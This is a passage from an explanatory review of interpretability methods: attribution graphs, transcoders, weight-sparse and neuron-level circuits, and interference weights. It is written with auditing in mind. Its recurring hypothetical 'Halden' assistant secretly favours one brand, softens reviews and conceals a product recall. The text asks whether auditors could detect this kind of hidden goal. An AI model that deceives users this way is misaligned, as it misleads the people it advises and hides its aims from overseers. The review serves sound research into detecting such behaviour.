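Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".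 They had labeled and grouped the features before running such tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

Some confirmed predictions are weak evidence. The tests use the same frozen attention patterns as the graph, and the edges are linear effects of one feature on another, so suppressing one feature will almost certainly weaken the next, whatever the model normally does. Effects further along the graph, especially the change in the model's answer, are much stronger evidence.

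### What freezing leaves unexplained

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted word "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head had matched the two mentions of "Aunt". Older methods could explain this case, so the researchers concede that their method might count as a step backwards.

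The gap is more serious for a question with a right answer. When Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had deliberately left out the same step in their study of Chinchilla. Later researchers have tried to add attention patterns to the graphs.

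A graph for the Halden assistant could fail in the same way. If the user lists five coffee machines and the assistant recommends the Halden, the graph might trace the brand name back to the user's list. But the preference could lie in what made an attention head attend to that item rather than the other four.

Inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to explain why the default features are inactive, but the graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, so contrast pairs are sometimes still necessary. An assistant that keeps quiet about a product recall would be a similar case, because the behavior to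 explain is an omission.

### How much of the model the graphs capture

Without error nodes, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

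Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no inputs. The completeness score also gives credit for partly explained steps. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, the scores for the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78.

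Circuit tracing is likely to work less well on unusual prompts. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is discouraging for safety work, which often concerns unusual inputs.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on the second feature of removing the first. In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model with its error nodes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Over many layers, the effects became less similar.

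Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a rough judgement by people who know the tools well, and even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. But the figure makes the successes much easier to interpret, and few researchers publish one. Anthropic's case studies, which include planning in poems and a model with a hidden goal, show that a mechanism exists in some cases, but they are a poor guide to how often someone would find one.

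### Replications and costs

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since rebuilt the method, mostly on small open models. Their joint report, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, describes the resulting graphs as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters also uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach the answer Austin, and has the same kind of shortcut. The team found that cross-layer transcoders work better than ordinary ones, but not dramatically. They also report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the circuit.

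Researchers had already worked out a circuit for the greater-than task, so it can serve as a comparison. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small had about 79 active features per token and matched the model's top token 59% of the time. Its graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" included features that promote later years. But some of these promote large numbers regardless of the start year, so they would favour 62 even when the start year is 90. Another is active only when the start year is between 06 and 14. One responds to odd years by promoting even ones, which doesn't help with the task.

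Hanna and colleagues found neurons that together compare years over the whole range. Goodfire notes that there may be many more narrow features like the one for 06 to 14, each covering its own range. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model uses many separate rules that the earlier analysis treated as one mechanism, or whether the transcoder has split one mechanism into pieces because its training rewards sparse features.

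Researchers have to train the transcoder before they can trace a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present free software for this training in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8, but still describe cross-layer transcoders as demanding to train and analyse.

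These costs are small for a company that trains large models. They are a bigger obstacle for the outside team in the Halden example, which would need access to the assistant's activations on a lot of text before it could draw a graph.

### Objections to learned dictionaries

All of this depends on the features being real parts of the model's computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual quality scores measure this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing. A language model explained what each feature responds to, and the score measured how well a language model could use that explanation to tell where the feature is active.

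In many settings, the random and trained models' features had similar explanation scores, and their reconstruction scores were often similar too. In a control that replaced the input tokens with random noise, explanation scores were no better than chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. An SAE could then find a feature for a particular word that doesn't reflect any learned computation.

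The result is a strong objection to the scores but a weaker one to the features. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models can be separated by how many different tokens their later-layer features respond to, with features in random models staying tied to one or a few. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that explanation scores did distinguish trained models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Interventions add evidence that a high explanation score could not provide, such as the finding that replacing Texas features with California features changed Haiku's answer to Sacramento. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models, which seems sensible.

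Another objection is that features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to make the features even narrower. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that have their own specific features, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Other researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels of generality, but for now people mostly handle the problem by grouping features by hand.

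Grouping features into supernodes is risky when the question is whether a model has a goal or only a collection of habits. A researcher could put the Halden assistant's features for gift advice, softened reviews and praise of quiet appliances in one supernode called "promote Halden". The diagram would then show a single goal, but only because the researcher had grouped the features. Intervening on the whole group wouldn't settle the question, because it would shift the recommendations whether the model had one goal or several separate habits.

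The dictionary might also lack a feature for a constant goal. The training objective penalises feature activation, so a transcoder is less likely to learn a feature that is active on every prompt. The goal could instead end up in a constant term or in the error nodes. If the transcoder did learn such a feature, it would appear in an attribution graph, which, unlike patching, doesn't subtract what two prompts have in common.

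Transcoders can also reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how it computes them. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, similar to the circular method in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain features such as one for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. According to the joint report, training a transcoder preserves information but not its geometric arrangement, so many separate features can stand in for a single curve. Ameisen and colleagues note that the two descriptions partly agree, since both combine a rough size with an exact last digit. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Other researchers use the model's own neurons instead of learned dictionaries.

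Addition also shows how unreliable feature labels can be. The researchers could check each arithmetic feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature as "the answer ends in 5" when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for concepts such as the many shades of refusal.

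## Neurons and sparse weights as the units

SAEs and transcoders have their own training objectives, so when a feature looks odd, a researcher can't be sure whether the oddity comes from the model or the dictionary. Researchers can avoid using a dictionary by training a new kind of language model whose parts are easier to interpret, or by returning to the neurons of ordinary models to check whether they are as hard to interpret as most of the field believed.

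### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues prevented this in small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The number of weights kept shrinks over roughly the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand remains. A neuron with a handful of connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

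To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the model's error on the task within a fixed limit. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They fixed each node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. Averaged over 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones the same procedure found in a dense model that predicts code equally well.

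In early experiments, the researchers also tried patching with contrast pairs, which gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. One task requires the model to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Freezing nodes at their average over all kinds of code reveals that part. Averaging over a broad range of text might similarly help with a Halden preference that is active only when people are shopping, but not with one that is active on every text.

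### Circuits small enough to draw

The circuit for closing a quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so Gao and colleagues could draw all of it. A full explanation has to cover how the attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type, and also when it starts searching, which depends on its query. The query is nearly constant. Fixing it at one value throughout the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did. In effect, the head always searches for quotes, and no other part of the model has to activate it.

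The neurons and channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without knowing the task in advance, just by following the few edges there are. That would be a big advantage when looking for hidden goals, because nobody knows which task to test.

Another circuit closes a Python list with two brackets if the list sits inside another list, and with one if it doesn't. One attention channel is active on opening brackets. A head averages this signal over all the text so far and writes the result to the stream as a measure of depth. A second head applies a threshold to turn the depth into a yes or no. Because the model averages instead of counting, it should make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which may fall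 below the threshold.

The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. These predictions are the best evidence in the study, because one of them also held in dense models.

The successes are still a small and favourable sample. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the drawing add another 1,217. The circuit would probably be hard to trace without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, the models still represent some concepts across several nodes that also have other functions.

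### What sparsity costs

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have so far found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros.

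Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope to train a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and to learn from it which patterns to look for in other models.

They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, they placed a "bridge", a pair of small learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate predictions when a run starts in one model and crosses into the other. They then gave both models a string that opens with a double quote, changed the sparse model's channel for quote type to its single-quote value, and sent the change across the bridge. The four-layer dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line starting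 with "return" like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect.

This shows that a direction found in the sparse model can influence the dense one, but the dense model may still compute the quote type differently, since two networks can produce matching activations through different computations. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or goal-seeking. Even if that worked, a company would have to check that its product uses the same circuit as the sparse model.

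### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when single MLP weights matter, rather than starting from a task. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns yes or no for every token. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

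To score a description *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except at the tokens that *f* picks out. If *L*₀ is the intact model's loss, *L*₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L*_f the loss with the weight kept only where *f* applies, then

recovery = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀).

They also calculated recovery with the weight kept only where *f* does *not* apply, and called this the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, keeping it only where *f* applies raises the loss by 2, and keeping it only where *f* does not apply raises it by 9. Recovery is then 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if it scored at least 0.75 with a description that applied to no more than half of all tokens.

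The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
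| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia (70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training helps. But even in the best model, about 85% of the surviving weights fail the strictest test. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass it. Describing *when* a weight matters also doesn't explain what it contributes to the answer.

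For dense models, these results suggest that raw weights are the wrong unit. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a better one by splitting a trained model's weights into a sum of simpler components, ideally so that only a few matter on any given input. Two such methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. They decompose weights, while SAEs decompose activations, but the main worry about SAEs still applies. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned component might reflect the model's computation or just the objective used for the decomposition.

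### The case for ordinary neurons

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most of this effort to untangle networks is unnecessary. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made polysemantic neurons famous, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

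His best-known example is the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

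People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a new label alone proves little. The additional images are better evidence, because if the network had combined cats and cars arbitrarily, we would have no reason to expect it to respond to pool tables.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron in a language model first detects the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step is a small extension of the one before, though the meanings might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines concepts because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about either concept from the combination.

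The two explanations make different predictions about networks that are short of neurons. Superposition should force a smaller network to combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones just have coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In the original model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he reports that 99% to 100% were. If others reproduce this, it will be a serious problem for the claim that superposition made those neurons hard to read, at least in image models.

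The evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

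The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, because the older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer one, reporting that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The tools are much better and the standard has also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the increase comes from each.

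### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't consider the work a significant update to the big picture. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the disagreement: it has one meaning if a shared history is enough to make two meanings one, but at least two if a single description has to cover everything that activates it.

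Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that his percentages depend on such choices and on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In his experience, including the weak responses mostly adds related meanings and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable. He argues against a single standard for all neurons and cautions against treating the 90% as precise. This means that another team couldn't easily check the number.

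An auditor might not care how many meanings a neuron has, as long as someone can write a description that correctly predicts what the neuron does on new text. Cammarata and his Goodfire colleagues tested such descriptions in a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks and only a few process any given token.

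They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neurons' activations on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, so the model would give the correct next token roughly 6% less probability on average. This suggests that researchers can usually concentrate on the strong activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe. It doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens.

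AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. In one test, a second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is an easy baseline. A description that mentioned only ships would be enough to rule out a recipe or a football report. Distinguishing passages about the Titanic from passages about other ships would be a much better test of the description.

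In a harder test, the judge model had to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the simulated values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair, but this figure applies only where the neuron is highly active. Finally, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that covers only the topic that activates a neuron most strongly could pass this last test and still miss everything else that activates it.

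Tigges and colleagues also propose a better way to count a neuron's meanings. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group its activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This method partly answers Nanda's objection, because a neuron can play the same role in the network on texts that look unrelated to a reader. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

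Weak activations matter more for a hidden preference than these averages suggest. Suppose the Halden bias consists of hundreds of neurons, each slightly more active than it would be in an honest assistant. Removing them could erase the behaviour an auditor is looking for but hardly change the average loss on ordinary text, since very little of that text is about coffee machines. The descriptions would probably miss the bias too, because they are most precise about strong activations.

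### From readable neurons to circuits

Researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons affect one another. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and in any pair the earlier neuron may affect the later one. Researchers can follow the few connections in a weight-sparse model, but in a dense model they still need a method for finding the connections that matter.

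*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why neurons did so badly in earlier comparisons with SAE features. An MLP mixes its neurons' activations before writing the result to the residual stream, and earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of this mixed output as their "neurons". On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

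Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they estimate a neuron's importance. They freeze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current prompt, much as Ameisen and colleagues do for attribution graphs, and then need only one backward pass. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons left the model almost unable to do the task, so the circuit was also nearly complete. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons in a much smaller model.

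The method also found small groups of neurons that connect a city to its state in questions about state capitals, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. So another model's neurons contain a counterpart to the intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. The method doesn't require training a dictionary, and it has no error nodes because it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. It can also compute importance scores without contrast pairs, though the test still compares two forms of the same verb.

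Like attribution graphs, these circuits don't explain why a head attends where it does. The tasks are also narrow, as in most circuit research. Even readable neurons may together form only a collection of partial rules, as they did for arithmetic.

Descriptions of individual neurons can also miss what the neurons do in combination. Nanda doubts that reading neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The descriptions of both neurons could be accurate without mentioning the plan. Cammarata is more hopeful. He expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they could be doing. But he calls his strongest conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability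 needs, highly speculative.

One neuron he describes, which thezvi quotes, tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. The Halden assistant could easily have a neuron like this, and it would often be active when the assistant gives honest advice about coffee machines. To find out whether the neuron is related to the preference, the outside team would have to trace what activates it when the Halden is among the options, and check whether the same things activate it when the best bargain is a rival's machine.

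## From one prompt to a general mechanism

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. The outside team could draw an accurate graph of why the Halden assistant writes "Halden" in a gift list and still not know whether the same features soften a review the next day. To describe a goal, the team would need to know which connections between features hold on every prompt and why attention heads attend where they do. It would also have to label far more features than anyone could by hand, and follow the computation through text that the assistant itself has written.

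### Weights that hold on every prompt

An edge in an attribution graph is a feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and part of that weight never changes. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight, because the original model doesn't store it as a single number. For a feature *s* and a later feature *t* in a cross-layer transcoder, it is

*V*(*s*→*t*) = (sum of what *s* writes at the layers before *t*) · (the direction that *t* reads).

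This covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Routes through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend, which differs from prompt to prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, which should show what can activate it on any prompt. Many of the connections had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer coordinates, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some weight between them. Two features can have a large weight between them and never be active on the same text. Connections like this, which do nothing useful, are called interference weights.

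One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

*V*(*s*→*t*) × E[*aₛaₜ*] / E[*aₜ*],

where *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the features' activities and E is the average over a lot of text. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together drops to 0. With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. However, some tiny weights also rose to the top just because their features often occur together. The measure handles inhibition badly too, since a feature that reliably switches another one off is rarely active at the same time. An assistant that keeps quiet about a product recall might depend on exactly that kind of connection.

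Virtual weights are easier to read within a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on two-digit addition, most connections were interpretable. For example, features for writing a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Shopping advice is not as clearly bounded as two-digit addition.

In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to analysing a whole model at once. They trained a network to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, then repeated the training from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Even listing the weights is a problem for a large model, because the number of pairs of features grows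 with the square of the number of features. The 30 million features of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs.

Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that these weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail.

### Interference in a one-layer model

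In August 2026, Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They then replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in total.

They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight *w* that leads directly to a token's logit, it is

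½ *w*² × E[*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the activity of the weight's source and *p* is the probability the model gives to the token. Suppose *s* is 1 in two cases. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, more than 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if other parts of the model make its token very unlikely.

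Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows the difference. After the token "IN", the model has to predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and puts "E" second, after "T", which follows "IN" more often.

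Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a weight helps or harms. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by about 0.07.

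This still leaves many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also ignores the effect of removing many weights together. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

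A one-layer model is close to the easiest possible case. The meanings of the tokens and logits are known, and the model has no normalisation steps and no chains of features across layers. The study is good evidence that interference occurs in trained language models, and larger models probably have it too. The percentages could be quite different there, though, and the scores would be hard to compute for a frontier model.

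Both scores also depend on the text used to calculate them. A weight that matters only when someone is choosing a coffee machine would have almost no effect on ordinary text, so a filter would probably discard it along with the interference. On honest product reviews, the weight might count as harmful. To keep the weight, the outside team would have to guess in advance that the goal is active in shopping conversations and calculate the scores on those.

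### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs keep attention patterns fixed, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the missing explanation. If SAEs describe the residual stream at both the query position and the key position as a sum of features, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

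score = Σ *fᵢ gⱼ* (*vᵢ* · *Wvⱼ*) + remaining terms.

Here *fᵢ* is the activity of feature *i* at the position the head attends from, and *gⱼ* is the activity of feature *j* at the position it attends to. The features' directions are *vᵢ* and *vⱼ*, and *W* combines the head's query and key weights. The remaining terms contain constants and SAE errors. A large positive term for a pair of features means the pair increased the head's attention to that position.

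The researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so no edge passes through more than one head in a row. But they lose the transcoder's linear description of the MLPs, and their estimates of effects through the MLPs may apply only to the prompt being studied.

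The researchers returned to two prompts that the earlier graphs had failed to explain. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, the relevant heads respond to features at "Sally" that mark it as a name, and specifically as an aunt's or uncle's name. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to alter fewer than half as many heads if they stopped the other heads from compensating.

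For the question about the end of the Second World War, some heads attend to 1945 because "correct answer" features are active there. The researchers could shift Haiku's answer by suppressing these features at the right option and adding them at a wrong one. This traces the answer one step further back than the original graph did. But error nodes hide much of the input to the "correct answer" features, so it is still unclear how the model recognises 1945 as correct.

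Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answers the question of whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. They had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A mechanism that works for both colours and sums is much closer to what a goal would require than one that works for a single template, though the researchers say they don't yet know how many kinds of question it covers.

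A position's attention score still doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the Halden assistant attends to the Halden in a list of five machines, the reason could be a feature that raises the Halden's score or one that lowers the scores of the other four. The method calculates the scores for every position, but someone has to find the important negative terms by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable low-dimensional components.

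### Labelling graphs automatically

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher can take one to two hours to fully annotate one attribution graph, mostly to read the features and sort them into supernodes. Patel and colleagues gave this job to a small language model, GPT-5 mini. It described each feature using five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then grouped the descriptions. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

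They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A language model had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to a group, using only a description of the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, using passages of text, both kinds of group scored about 82%. The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

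Groups that are easy to describe score well on these tests, even if their features do different jobs. The program receives only the features' descriptions and the prompt, not the connections between features. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It could easily put all the Halden assistant's features about coffee machines in one group, even if they belonged to separate habits.

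In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by what they do. For each neuron, their program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models write labels for the groups, and the program scores the labels by how well they predict the profiles. On eight groups from the state-capital task, automatic and human labels predicted the inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic labels predicted the outputs better, at 0.81 against 0.65. This comparison slightly favors the automatic labels, because the program generates several and keeps the one with the best score.

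Their profiles also show why reading only the text around a feature's strongest activations can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

A third approach, probe prompting, tests each feature on new sentences about a concept, such as a sentence describing Dallas as a city in Texas, and then groups features that respond similarly. When the developer swapped the city and state in a prompt, about 64% of the features carried over. The overlap was roughly 80% to 92% in early layers but at most about half in late ones. The results come from a few short factual prompts, and the developer had not yet tested the groups with interventions. Still, they suggest that a list of features from one graph will miss many of the late-layer features that do the same job on another prompt.

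### A thousand tokens, a hundred prompts

Suppose the outside team wants to trace everything the Halden assistant writes in reply to 100 prompts, and each reply has 1,000 tokens. With one graph per token, that is

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 graphs.

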